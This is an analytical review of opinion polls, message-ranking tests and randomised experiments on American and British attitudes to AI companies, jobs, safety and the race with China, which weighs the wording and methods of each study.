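The last two rows are competing options from a single question. Trump voters preferred the company tax to the wealth tax by 50 to 20, and Harris voters preferred it by 47 to 33.

The gap shrinks as the questions move from the whole economy to AI companies, and it disappears on the company tax. Trump voters may resist a general attack on corporations and the rich but accept an accusation against one industry. A tax on the companies that profit most from AI targets them for a specific reason, while a tax on large fortunes also falls on people who made their money in farmland or car dealerships.

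But the gap closes mostly because Harris voters' support falls, from 88 percent in the first row to 47 percent on the company tax, while Trump voters' support rises from 41 to 50 percent. There are ordinary explanations for the drop among Harris voters.

The question offered a choice between the company tax and a wealth tax, which a third of Harris voters preferred. Eighty percent of Harris voters and 70 percent of Trump voters picked one of the two taxes, so Harris voters were still more willing to choose a tax. The question also gave respondents no way to reject the programme itself. In the same survey, 22 percent of Trump voters and 8 percent of Harris voters said the government should not intervene at all to protect people from AI job losses. Trump voters who held that view could only pick the tax they minded less or say they weren't sure, and 29 percent of Trump voters said they weren't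 sure.

At the other end of the table, answers to the question about a rigged America were probably influenced by feelings about Trump, who had been president for almost a year. In the same December survey, 83 percent of Harris voters and 40 percent of Trump voters said that their lives had become less affordable, though that question mentioned neither corporations nor the wealthy. The rival statement, that people who work hard and play by the rules can get ahead, may also appeal more to conservatives.

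The fairest comparison in the table is between price controls and making tech companies pay for lost jobs, since both set a company's freedom to profit against some restraint. Support was 2 points higher among Trump voters and 4 points lower among Harris voters when the question named "tech companies" instead of "big corporations." These differences are small, and the remedy changed along with the target. A proper test of the target's effect would keep the remedy and the rival option fixed and randomly vary whether the question named AI companies, big corporations or billionaires.

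Another set of questions gives somewhat more support to the idea of a narrow target. For the climate coalition America Is All In, Blue Rose Research showed people random pairs of complaints about AI data centres and asked which concerned them more. Harris voters and Trump voters each chose the complaint that data centres benefit large tech companies more than the surrounding community in 53 percent of its pairings. Harris voters chose the complaint that tech companies will pressure local governments to give up public land or farmland in 56 percent of its pairings, and Trump voters chose it in 63 percent. Both complaints are specific accusations against companies, and Trump voters chose them at least as often as Harris voters did. But every option was a complaint, so the results don't show whether one side was less worried about data centres overall.

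The kind of harm matters too. AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026) reports a January survey of 2,830 likely voters. By 68 percent to 15, they supported making AI companies legally responsible when someone uses their models to cause serious harm, such as a bioweapon or an attack with mass casualties, even though the question included the objection that this could "unfairly punish developers for misuse by bad actors". Support was 74 percent among Democrats and 67 percent among Republicans, a gap of 7 points, compared with 18 between Harris and Trump voters on paying for lost jobs. Many Republicans may be less willing to hold companies responsible for layoffs than for a bioweapon because they regard layoffs as a normal part of business.

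The table is strong evidence that about half of Trump voters side against tech companies on AI and jobs and only 24 to 30 percent side with them, but much weaker evidence that narrowing the target wins over more of these voters.

### Are these false choices?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes innovation, thinks the Blue Rose results are worth very little. Its *Polling as Propaganda* argues that the questions present "false and tendentious dichotomies". ITIF says the question about priorities assumes that workers can gain only if tech companies lose, but that economic research shows technologies that raise productivity broadly raise living standards. If a question sounds like a choice between helping workers and enriching corporations, most people will choose the workers.

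Blue Rose could answer that the question states a downside for each option, lower profits for helping workers and lost jobs for the incentives. The question also includes a real argument for the tech companies' side, that America would outcompete the rest of the world. ITIF replaced that argument with an ellipsis when it quoted the question. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* quoted the downside of the incentives in full but dropped the limit on profits from the workers' option. Both versions make the question look more lopsided than it was.

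This answer is only partly convincing, because the drawbacks are not equally painful. Most respondents would notice no harm from limiting a tech company's profits, but they might lose their own jobs if American jobs were eliminated. The workers' option could have mentioned higher taxes, slower progress in medicine or a Chinese lead, any of which would have made the choice harder. The question about unlimited profits can't be defended this way, because neither of its options states a drawback. It also combines a limit on profits with payment for lost jobs, so someone who liked only one of them had no accurate answer to give.

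More seriously, the poll offers no option to help displaced workers while leaving tech profits alone. ITIF would presumably choose that option, since it complains that federal, state and local governments do a poor job of getting displaced workers back into jobs. Without it, nobody can tell whether the 58 percent wanted to limit profits or merely accepted limits for the sake of the workers. The words "even if" suggest they merely accepted them.

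The alternative offered in a forced-choice poll can greatly change the result. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters in June 2026 to choose between banning local data centres and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres with safety requirements and job protections, support for the ban fell to 38 percent. Changing the alternative also reduced support for a ban on more powerful AI systems, from 63 percent to 21 percent.

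ITIF also says that Blue Rose primed people with loaded language about a rigged economy and then treated their 64 percent agreement as confirmation. The sentence it quotes about stacking the deck is from the slides' introduction, which Blue Rose wrote for readers, and nothing suggests that respondents saw it. Blue Rose asked the question about a rigged America three months before the March survey, so it could not have primed the March answers unless the same people took both surveys. The complaint would be stronger if it were about question order. The 6,594 people who chose between workers and profits also answered a series of questions about losing jobs to AI, and the slides do not give the order. If the questions about job losses came first, they could easily have pushed people towards the workers, much as questions about corporate conduct lowered support for bailouts in the experiment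 by Colonnelli and colleagues.

ITIF also says that Blue Rose buried the finding that Americans are evenly split on AI's future, 44 percent optimistic and 41 percent pessimistic, beneath the finding that 69 percent think AI smarter than humans would be mostly harmful, but both findings are on the same slide. ITIF is right that the firm had a partisan purpose, since the last slide is about which videos raise support for Democrats. That does not make the percentages false, but it is a good reason to wonder which questions the firm asked and left out.

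ITIF goes too far in concluding that the answers show "nothing" about what people want. The wording was the same for everyone, so it cannot by itself explain why Harris and Trump voters answered differently. People also did not simply choose whatever sounded kind to workers. When Blue Rose asked how the government should protect people from AI job losses, 54 percent chose creating jobs and only 17 percent chose giving people money. The 58 percent is decent evidence that the promise of beating other countries, with job losses attached, appeals to few people in either party, but it is a poor estimate of how many Americans want to limit tech profits.

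### Care or speed

The usual reply to anyone who accuses AI companies of racing recklessly is that if America slows down, China will win. Several pollsters have tested this argument by making people choose between care and speed.

One of the most quoted results comes from an AIPI survey of 1,040 Americans in late June 2024. According to TIME, 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful option included preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a voter who worried mainly about China could easily choose it. The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen still lists the result as showing that Americans reject competition with China as a reason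 to leave AI unregulated, which goes beyond what the question asked.

The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 1,228 people that included a question with beating China as its premise. Respondents chose between two ways to keep America's lead. Forty-five percent preferred export controls and security requirements that would hold China back, 25 percent preferred subsidies and less regulation to speed America up, and 30 percent were unsure. Democrats and Republicans gave nearly the same answers. Deregulation was the less popular option even when presented as a way to win the race, although the more popular option put most of the burden on China.

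In its December 2025 poll on who should oversee AI, Fox News also asked what the top priority of American AI policy should be. Eighty percent chose "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States", and 19 percent chose "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" (Fox News, 2025). Balara reports that majorities in every group chose careful development, though men, Republicans, conservatives and people over 65 were somewhat more inclined to choose speed. Few people oppose caution when no downside is mentioned, and neither option mentioned one.

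In its 2025 survey, Gallup stated the drawback of each option. Its partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, which had no obvious reason to want a result favoring caution. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 percent wanted the fastest possible development even if it meant fewer rules. Support for the rules was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among Republicans. This is the most balanced of the published questions, though "maintain" makes the rules sound as if they already exist, which probably raised support for them.

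In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters to choose between helping American companies develop AI quickly and more active government review of advanced models. They chose review by 69 percent to 19, and the Republicans among them chose it by 62 to 23.

Some polls ask voters to weigh AI safety against the risk of losing the lead to China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, summarises an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research, the polling firm where he works. A majority preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats and independents, though more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Swartz gives no percentages for this question, so it is hard to say how far below 80 percent the majority was. Public First (2025), in survey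 slides on ITIF's website, found people torn over whether slowing AI would be worth it if that let China take the lead. The AIPI's June survey also told voters that opponents of shared international safety standards feared slowing down while China developed AI without restrictions. Support for the standards was 55 percent to 26, and among Republicans 49 to 33, lower than for any of the survey's eight items on federal oversight.

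| Poll | Care | Speed | Price of care stated in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | 80% | 9% | Slower development |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 80% | 19% | None |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 69% | 19% | None |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Majority | Not given | Possible loss of the lead to China |

People seem quite willing to accept delay but less willing to accept losing to China, though differences in wording and sampling could explain some of this. In the Gallup survey, 79 percent said it was important for America to have more advanced AI than other countries. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* draws a similar conclusion from a nationally weighted panel. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a lower figure, with 43 percent calling American leadership extremely or very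 important. Most people want America both to lead and to be careful, and they disagree about what to give up only when a poll makes them choose.

All of these questions concern a race between countries, whereas the argument that blames companies concerns a race between firms such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An American law could restrain all the American firms but not a Chinese one, so a voter who chooses speed over care because of China might still want to stop American firms from rushing each other. The polls show that most people reject the companies' excuse that they must move fast because of China, but don't measure whether people blame the companies for racing each other.

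The closest question is about how fast companies should work. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that in the Axios Harris 100 poll, 77 percent wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23 percent wanted them to develop it quickly, even at the price of mistakes. This question is at least about companies, and both options carry a cost. But it does not mention rivals, so it says nothing about whether people think competition is what makes companies hurry. None of these pollsters asked about firms racing each other. A question that did might offer a choice like this one, which is only an illustration:

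> AI companies release systems before they understand them, because each is afraid that a rival will get there first.

> Competition between AI companies gives people better and cheaper products sooner, and companies that release bad ones lose customers.

The second statement matters as much as the first. Americans generally like competition between businesses, and of the arguments that blame companies, only the accusation of racing has to overcome that preference.

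### Choosing is not the same as changing one's mind

Everyone in a forced-choice poll reads both options and answers once, so the pollster cannot tell a new opinion from an old one. If two people pick the option that makes tech companies pay for lost jobs, their answers count equally, even if one has believed in it for years and the other has just read about it and found it slightly less objectionable than the alternative.

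Asking the same question twice does not show why the answers changed. In January 2026 and again in June, the AIPI asked voters, in the same words, about limiting the sharing of AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries. Support rose from 50 percent to 64 percent, and opposition fell from 23 percent to 16 percent. Opinion may well have changed, perhaps because of the news in April that Anthropic was restricting a model able to find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software. The web panels could also have included a different mix of people. A group that had campaigned for export controls that spring could not honestly credit its campaign with the 14-point rise.

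A forced choice also doesn't measure how much people care about the issue. A voter may side firmly with displaced workers in a poll but choose a candidate based on grocery prices. In Blue Rose's tracking, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue over the year.

Blue Rose wrote both sides of its questions, but in a campaign the companies write their own reply, and a tech industry advertisement would be unlikely to describe its own position as profiting while eliminating jobs. Blue Rose based its claim about what wins votes on experiments with videos rather than on these questions, because such experiments can measure a change in opinion.

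## Tests in which people rate or rank messages

A forced-choice question reduces an argument to a line or two in the pollster's words. To learn how voters respond to what public figures actually say, Toscano and Stone included quotations from five people who speak about AI to shape opinion in their Institute for Family Studies (IFS) survey of almost 6,200 Americans. They removed the speakers' names, put the quotations in random order and asked whether people agreed with each one.

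### Five quotations without names

The five speakers were Pope Leo XIV; Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri; Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; David Sacks, the investor who became Trump's adviser on AI; and Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI. The word counts below are approximate.

| Speaker | Main claim | Who or what acts in the quotation | Length | Agree |
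|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | Builders of AI must use moral discernment in their work | The builders | 25 words | 60% |
| Josh Hawley | AI is against the working man and is installing a rich elite | AI | 40 words | 44% |
| Sam Altman | Faster science through AI will greatly improve life | AI | 60 words | 38% |
| David Sacks | America should clear away red tape so that its companies win | The country | 50 words | 35% |
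| Marc Andreessen | Developing AI is a moral obligation and nothing to fear | Society | 55 words | 32% |

Eighteen percent of voters disagreed with Altman, 21 percent with Sacks and 31 percent with Andreessen. The pope and Hawley had the highest net agreement (agreement minus disagreement). Hawley's net score was above Altman's 20 points, so fewer than 24 percent of voters can have disagreed with Hawley, and about a third or more neither agreed nor disagreed. Toscano and Stone report figures for voters as a whole, so the results don't show whether members of Hawley's own party were more likely to agree with him.

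They conclude that calls for careful stewardship, "or even condemnation", win much more agreement than expansive praise of AI. That is a fair reading of these five quotations, but the test gives little evidence about blaming companies. Hawley is the only speaker who attacks anyone, and he says that AI itself works against the working man and "is operating to install a rich and powerful elite". He doesn't say who builds or owns the systems, and the elite benefits from the harm without clearly causing it. Someone could agree with him because they resent the rich or because they fear AI.

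Only the pope talks about the builders of AI, and he asks them to have a conscience without accusing them of lacking one. An AI company could endorse his statement. The 60 percent who agreed with it may think the companies already meet this standard, or may blame them for falling far short of it.

Sacks says nearly the opposite of what a critic of the companies would, since he wants the country to do everything it can "to help our companies win". Of the voters polled, 21 percent disagreed with him and 44 percent took neither side. If most voters were angry at AI companies, one might expect more of them to disagree. But Sacks also appeals to national pride, and a voter who distrusts OpenAI may still want America to win.

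The quotations differ in other ways that could explain their ranking. The two most popular were also the two shortest, and a long quotation gives people more to object to. The pope is calm, Hawley is angry and Andreessen is grandiose, and a voter who expects AI to speed up medical research may still dislike Altman calling this "hugely exciting". Toscano and Stone also chose the passages, and an industry group could easily have picked a modest sentence from Andreessen and an overheated one from a critic. None of the five speakers warns that AI could escape human control or help someone build a weapon, so the test has no argument about the dangers of the technology itself to compare with Hawley's, and it comes closer to comparing the speakers' tone than whom they blame.

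Many voters who worried about AI or wanted its companies held liable did not agree with Hawley's populist attack. When the same survey asked voters to choose one of four descriptions of AI, 36 percent chose "a big threat", 35 percent "concerning", 21 percent "intriguing" and 8 percent "exciting". Since 71 percent chose a negative description and 44 percent agreed with Hawley, at least 27 percent were worried about AI but did not agree with him. About 80 percent wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for harms to children, so roughly a third of voters or more supported liability but did not agree with Hawley. Some may have found his attack overwrought, and others may have had no opinion about elites.

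### How a ranking test keeps score

Voters in the IFS test could agree with every quotation they read. Trippenbach and colleagues, in their work for the Seismic Foundation, instead used MaxDiff, a ranking method that requires people to choose between messages.

Their test showed each person 15 screens of four messages, drawn from a pool of 18. Each message therefore appeared about 3.3 times per person, or about 3,540 times across all 1,063 people.

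Two clicks on a screen, one for the best message and one for the worst, reveal a good deal. If someone picks A as best and D as worst from A, B, C and D, then A beats the other three, and B and C both beat D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown, so the two clicks settle five of the six possible comparisons. The simplest way to turn the clicks into a score is:

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown

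The score runs from −1 for a message that people always pick as worst to +1 for one they always pick as best. Research firms often fit a statistical model to the choices instead, which usually gives a similar ranking. The messages and numbers in this example are invented.

| Message | Shown | Best | Worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots are harming children | 3,540 | 1,300 | 500 | +0.23 |
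| A few rich owners will take all the gains from AI | 3,540 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 0 |
| AI uses too much electricity | 3,540 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

The last two messages both score zero. People rarely react to the one about electricity. The one about rich owners provokes a reaction on two screens out of three, but as many people hate it as love it. If the people who love it were mostly Democrats and those who hate it mostly Republicans, it would suit a campaign that wanted only Democratic votes but probably not a campaign for a bipartisan bill. The average score doesn't show this split, and a message that blames companies could plausibly divide people the same way.

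MaxDiff scores are also relative. People pick one best and one worst message on each screen, so the scores of all the messages must average zero, however good or bad the messages are. They can't answer "none of these". A message that comes last may still move many people, and adding a few weak messages to the list would raise its score even if its wording stayed the same.

### Jobs and children first, extinction last

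Trippenbach and colleagues ran their test on October 20 and 21, 2025, with people from five online panels, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (the danger that AI destroys humanity). They kept the messages about the same length but varied the tactics, such as stating a risk, appealing to a consensus or telling a story.

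Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. The children messages also varied least in how well they did, so it hardly mattered which one people saw. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People tended to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling. Existential risk did worst, ranking last or second to last of the six themes in most groups and only fourth even among people aged 18 to 24.

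The mental health theme did badly mostly because of one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." That message blames the AI and doesn't mention the company that sold it. Without the therapist message, the theme averaged zero, because people chose the other two messages as best and worst about equally often.

Of the six themes, inequality is closest to the charge that companies put profit and a rich elite first. Its low score is only weak evidence against blaming the companies, because a message can deplore inequality without accusing any firm. Inequality messages did better with people aged 25 to 34 than with other age groups, although jobs and children beat the more abstract themes at every age. The sample probably contained fewer than 200 people aged 25 to 34, so the age result is tentative and needs a larger test. No theme covers the other two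 charges, that companies are untrustworthy and that they are racing recklessly.

Trippenbach and colleagues grouped their messages by type of harm, not by who causes it. A message about lost jobs can blame employers, AI companies or nobody, so the average for a theme's three messages can mix these approaches. Researchers could adapt the method to test the effect of blaming AI companies by writing two versions of a message on each theme, one that blames the companies and one that describes the same harm without mentioning them. Because all 12 messages would be in the same ranking, comparing the two versions on each theme would show whether blaming the companies helped, and whether it helped more for jobs than for extinction.

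They explain the weak results for existential risk without reference to blame, arguing that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to dangers they can connect to their own lives. They acknowledge that they infer this from research in other fields and have no direct experiments on AI messages. The last reason fits the results best, since almost everyone can picture losing a job or worrying about a child. Avoidance of death fits less well, because messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about death and did better.

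The jobs messages scored best, but in focus groups for the same project, people cared deeply about jobs and rarely connected the threat to political action. They often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility, so in Iyengar's terms they held themselves responsible for the cure. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, and the focus groups suggest that the jobs theme might not do this reliably. Blaming an AI company might shift responsibility away from workers, which would make jobs the theme where naming a culprit helps most, but the theme scores can't confirm this.

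People can rank a danger last and still think it matters. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* summarises an earlier survey about a statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research group. In that survey, 59 percent of the public agreed and 26 percent disagreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement blames nobody, so it is a fairly pure technology argument, and it got nearly the same level of agreement as the pope's sentence in the IFS survey. The match is partly a coincidence, because the two surveys are years apart and had different samples.

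Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that often works on AI risk, then looked at why people disagreed. The most common reason, which 36 percent of them mentioned, was that other problems were more important, especially climate change. They were objecting more to the word "priority" than to the danger. This explains how a message can win a majority on its own but rank last against messages about jobs and children.

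### Lists with other culprits

In a British survey, people most often chose a danger from the technology as AI's most important drawback. Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) describes the survey, which covered 2,004 adults in the first quarter of 2026. Teneo, which advises companies on communications, wanted to find out how to win support for AI. It condensed the case against AI into six arguments and asked people which was the most important drawback. The middle column of the table shows who or what is held responsible in Teneo's short summary of each argument.

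| Argument against AI | Who or what does the harm | Chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable, perhaps irreversible harm | A technology that outruns regulation | 24% |
| Fraud and abuse | Fraudsters, child abusers and hostile states | 22% |
| Loss of middle-income jobs | Automation, with most gains going abroad | 15% |
| Damage to the creative industries | AI-made content | 13% |
| Surveillance and bias | Governments and businesses | 11% |
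| Use of electricity and other resources | The training and running of AI models | 6% |

Teneo concludes that safety has replaced jobs as the main worry. This seems to contradict the Seismic result, but the two tests measured different things. People in Britain chose the most important drawback, while the Americans chose the messages they found most compelling. Teneo's wording, "large-scale or irreversible harm", is also milder than the end of humanity and easier to believe. And Teneo let each person choose one argument, so an argument could do well if a quarter of people cared about it intensely, even if everyone else dismissed it. In MaxDiff, those dismissals would lower its score.

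The contrast is sharper when the results are split by age. Among Britons who gave an answer, the share who chose unpredictable harm rose steadily from 19 percent of those aged 18 to 24 to 31 percent of those over 65. In the American test, existential risk had one of its better rankings among the youngest adults. Neither pattern should count for much, because the tests differ so much in country, wording and method. Still, the two results are a reason not to treat extinction as a stand-in for every argument about technology, since a vaguer warning about losing control did well where extinction did badly.

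None of Teneo's six arguments is mainly an attack on AI companies. The argument about jobs comes closest to a complaint about who profits, but it sets Britain against foreign countries. Few people chose the argument about surveillance, which names both businesses and governments, even though only 19 percent of Teneo's respondents trusted the government to manage the future of AI and only 29 percent trusted tech companies. Perhaps mass surveillance feels remote, or people who distrust institutions still worry more about losing their money to a scammer.

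An American study ranked a longer list in a similar way. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes research and tools on reasoning, collected 16 common concerns about AI from the internet, and Travis M. reports how people rated them. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control rated well above the other concerns, which clustered closely together. These included inequality, for which *What concerns people about AI* gives the concentration of wealth as an example. Politics had no statistically significant effect on how worried people were overall, though conservatives were slightly less concerned about inequality and discrimination. One would expect a difference in that direction if the profit charge appeals more to the left.

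In both studies, several of the leading worries are about people who use AI to do harm, such as fraudsters, liars and dictators, rather than about AI companies or the AI itself. A campaigner who blames the companies for these harms must also argue that they should have stopped the people responsible. Many voters will accept that argument when the harm is serious, as the AI Policy Institute found when it asked about making developers legally responsible for a bioweapon attack. But neither study's list included a message that made this argument.

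Few published ratings and rankings include messages that explicitly attack AI companies. Blue Rose Research has published a video script that openly blames companies, in which "mega-corporations" want to fire everyone and "keep all the profits". But its experiments with such videos measured support for the Democratic Party.

Polls on data centres more often test messages about who would benefit than about who is to blame. *Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025), written for the progressive pollster Navigator Research, reported that the most appealing approach to building more of them was one that protected consumers from high costs and environmental damage, but people can like that approach without being angry at anyone.

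The Center for American Progress' *Utilities and Data Centers Polling* (2026) shows how a pollster might separate the effect of blaming companies from the effect of the proposed policy. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, wrote several messages about one policy: states that froze or lowered electricity rates would receive public money for their power grids, and households would save $900 over four years. One message told voters that they pay their bill every month and "deserve a fair deal in return". Another accused utility companies of raising bills "while they make huge profits". The scores would not carry over to AI, because people may have disliked electricity companies for much longer, but the design would, because each message presents the same remedy and the same savings.

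### When most people already agree

Jobs and children may have topped the Seismic ranking partly because people were already worried about them. In December 2025, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,800 registered voters for the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the big technology companies (*National Tracking Poll*, 2026). Sixty-nine percent agreed that AI would eliminate or reduce job opportunities, and 63 percent agreed that it would expose young people to harmful content online. An advertisement making either claim would therefore tell most of these voters something they already believed.

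Suppose 700 out of 1,000 voters already think AI threatens jobs, and a message about this raises the number to 710. Another message raises the number who think AI companies ignore their own safety warnings from 300 to 400. A poll of who agrees after each message would put the jobs message ahead, 710 to 400, even though it changed only 10 minds and the other changed 100. These figures are invented, but either an agreement poll or a MaxDiff could easily rank two real messages in the wrong order for the same reason.

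Supporters of AI can also find easy agreement. *Americans hold favorable views on AI benefits despite concerns* (Idaho Business Review, 2026) reports a HarrisX survey of more than 2,000 voters for the advocacy group Build American AI. Seventy-two percent agreed that AI could help people "spend less time on repetitive tasks", and 56 percent had a favourable view of AI's benefits. Six months earlier, 71 percent of voters in the IFS survey had chosen a negative description of AI's effect on society. Many people probably think both that AI will save them some tedious work and that it is a worry for the country, and each sponsor asked about the view that suited it. It is much less likely that opinion warmed between the two surveys.

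The more people already accept the argument that blames AI companies, the fewer it can still persuade, and estimates of how many accept it differ. The 64 percent who told Blue Rose that America was rigged had only one other substantive option, that it was mostly fair. When the same respondents could tick any of 14 statements about their own finances, 43 percent ticked that the very wealthy seem to play by different rules. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of five countries, 42 percent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 percent thought they did. So a charge of greed or indifference will be familiar to very roughly half the audience. For example, an Illinois participant in one of the foundation's focus groups already complained that "tech bros" "just see dollar signs".

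Repeating a familiar charge may still have an effect. In the bailout study by Colonnelli and colleagues, just reminding people of what they already thought about big companies lowered their support for bailouts. A familiar message may bring a belief to mind when people make a decision. It may also make an issue a higher priority for a voter, or get someone who already agrees to write a letter. Researchers can't detect these effects from ratings and rankings, because they have no comparison group that didn't see the messages.

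Teneo did have such a group when it tested arguments in favour of AI. Only one of the common arguments it tried measurably changed opinion. The promise of better public services, such as shorter waiting times in the National Health Service, raised support for AI from 45 percent to 56 percent and worked across parties and age groups. The arguments that failed included familiar promises about Britain's place in the world and people's personal wealth. Familiarity alone can't explain why they failed, since Teneo had drawn the successful argument from the same public debate. Teneo also asked 502 British technology professionals which arguments would work, and fewer than 2 percent could identify more than half of the ones that the public or politicians found most compelling.

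## Randomised experiments

Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether blaming AI companies persuades people better than describing the technology. Such an experiment would randomly assign some people to read that the companies are reckless and others to read that the systems are dangerous, then ask everyone how worried they are, whether they want regulation and whether they would do anything about it. One may exist, since campaigns keep many of their tests private and an academic study could have gone unnoticed. The known public experiments all changed something else about a message on AI, but they are still useful because several mention companies in passing or propose a remedy aimed at companies.

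Academics have mostly compared good news about AI with bad news. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) examined how texts and pictures affected support for developing, funding or banning AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either a positive or a negative account of AI's effect on the environment. The positive account made people more optimistic, less supportive of regulation and more willing to subsidise businesses that adopt AI. Neither study separates companies' actions from the effects of the technology.

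### A gloomy speech and a line about tycoons

A larger experiment comes closer, because two of its messages mention rich owners. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024, with funding from the Italian province of Bolzano. They randomly assigned about 8,100 respondents to read one of three short speeches on automation and AI by a fictitious politician, and the other 3,304 to a control group that read nothing.

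The optimistic speaker promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic speaker predicted fewer jobs and lower wages and promised to protect workers. The balanced speaker called the future uncertain, listed both kinds of effect and promised both kinds of policy. Readers had to answer questions about the speech correctly before continuing.

The table gives the difference between each group of readers and the control group, in percentage points. The row on big tech covers only the 10,877 people who passed an attention check.

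| Response | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene on AI and automation | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses when arguing for or against intervention | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Supports constraints on big tech | +2.4 | +4.8 | +2.5 |
| Says they would sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 (could be chance) |

In the control group, 64 percent already wanted politicians to intervene, so the pessimistic speech pushed a solid majority somewhat higher.

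That speech contains one sentence about the people who own the technology: "Benefits will be increasingly concentrated in the hands of tech tycoons." The speaker says the tycoons will profit but does not accuse them of causing the harm. The speaker blames automation and AI for making the future worse, and promises to protect workers from these technologies rather than from any company. Because the speech is mostly about technology's effect on jobs, the 6.7 points are poor evidence for the company-blaming argument, although someone could easily cite them that way.

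The balanced speaker also mentions tech tycoons, and the optimistic speaker does not. If that line made people want to restrain the companies, support for constraints on big tech should have risen only after the balanced and pessimistic speeches. Instead, the optimistic speech raised it as much as the pessimistic one did. Battiston and colleagues found that support for redistribution and education also rose, whatever people had read.

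Perhaps any speech about AI reminds people of things they want the government to do. Similarly, flattering and critical videos had the same effect as each other in the bailout study by Colonnelli and colleagues.

Dropout could also explain the difference between the speech groups and the control group. Some people quit the survey at the screen of questions about the speech, which the control group never saw, and they tended to be younger, poorer and less educated. Those who stayed may have been more patient, and patient people may tick more boxes on a list of policies. Battiston and colleagues reweighted the groups by age, gender, education, income and employment and got slightly stronger results, but reweighting can't correct for patience. Comparing one speech with another mostly avoids the problem. People who read the pessimistic speech were 9.3 points more likely to want intervention than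 people who read the optimistic one, but support for constraints on big tech hardly differed between speeches.

"Constraints on big tech" is also a loose measure of what a critic of AI companies would want. It combines a policy to break up the companies that dominate digital markets, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook and Google, with a policy to regulate AI and social media. The second would protect privacy, limit face recognition and stop companies spreading people's information without consent. Neither policy would make a company test its systems for dangers or pay for the harm those systems do, so a person who blamed OpenAI for ignoring safety warnings might not have ticked either.

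We could learn more about blame from data that Battiston and colleagues already have. They asked people to write two arguments for or against intervention, and had a language model sort the answers into eight themes, including mistrust of AI companies and mistrust of politicians. For the main analysis they merged the eight themes into four, so readers can't see whether the line about tycoons made people complain about companies more often. At the end of the survey they also asked how much people trusted the government, political parties, unions and tech tycoons, and those answers could be compared across the speeches in an afternoon.

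### Does politicising AI put people off?

The paper's best-known claim, made in its subtitle, is that politicising AI reduces "mobilization potential". Battiston and colleagues showed people three real Change.org petitions, one calling on policymakers to promote AI, one to protect workers from it, and one to do both. People could say which they would sign, if any, and follow a link at the end of the survey to sign it.

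About 43 percent said they would sign, but about 3 percent (320 people) did, or roughly one in fifteen of those who had said they would. The design caused part of this drop, because the survey company would not let the link appear straight after people said they would sign. Even so, if a message is judged by how many people say they will act, most of those people probably won't.

The optimistic and balanced speeches lowered the share of people willing to sign something by 3.0 and 3.5 points, while the pessimistic speech did not lower it. Among Americans, the first two speeches each lowered the share by 5.1 points, and the pessimistic speech raised it by 2.4 points, an increase small enough to be chance. People over 65 who read the pessimistic speech were 6.7 points more willing to sign. That result is strong enough to take seriously, though Battiston and colleagues looked at a dozen groups,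 which makes a chance finding more likely.

The title therefore claims too much. Telling people that AI is fine, or that it might be, made them less inclined to sign. Warning them didn't, and a warning is the only one of the three that resembles what critics of AI companies say. A second claim, that political speeches about AI reduce polarisation, has the same weakness. Battiston and colleagues measure polarisation in the petitions as

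polarisation = 4 × share choosing the optimistic petition × share choosing the pessimistic petition,

which reaches its maximum of 1 when half the people choose each. Relative to the control group, the index fell by 0.095 after the balanced speech and 0.037 after the optimistic one, and it rose by 0.013 after the pessimistic one.

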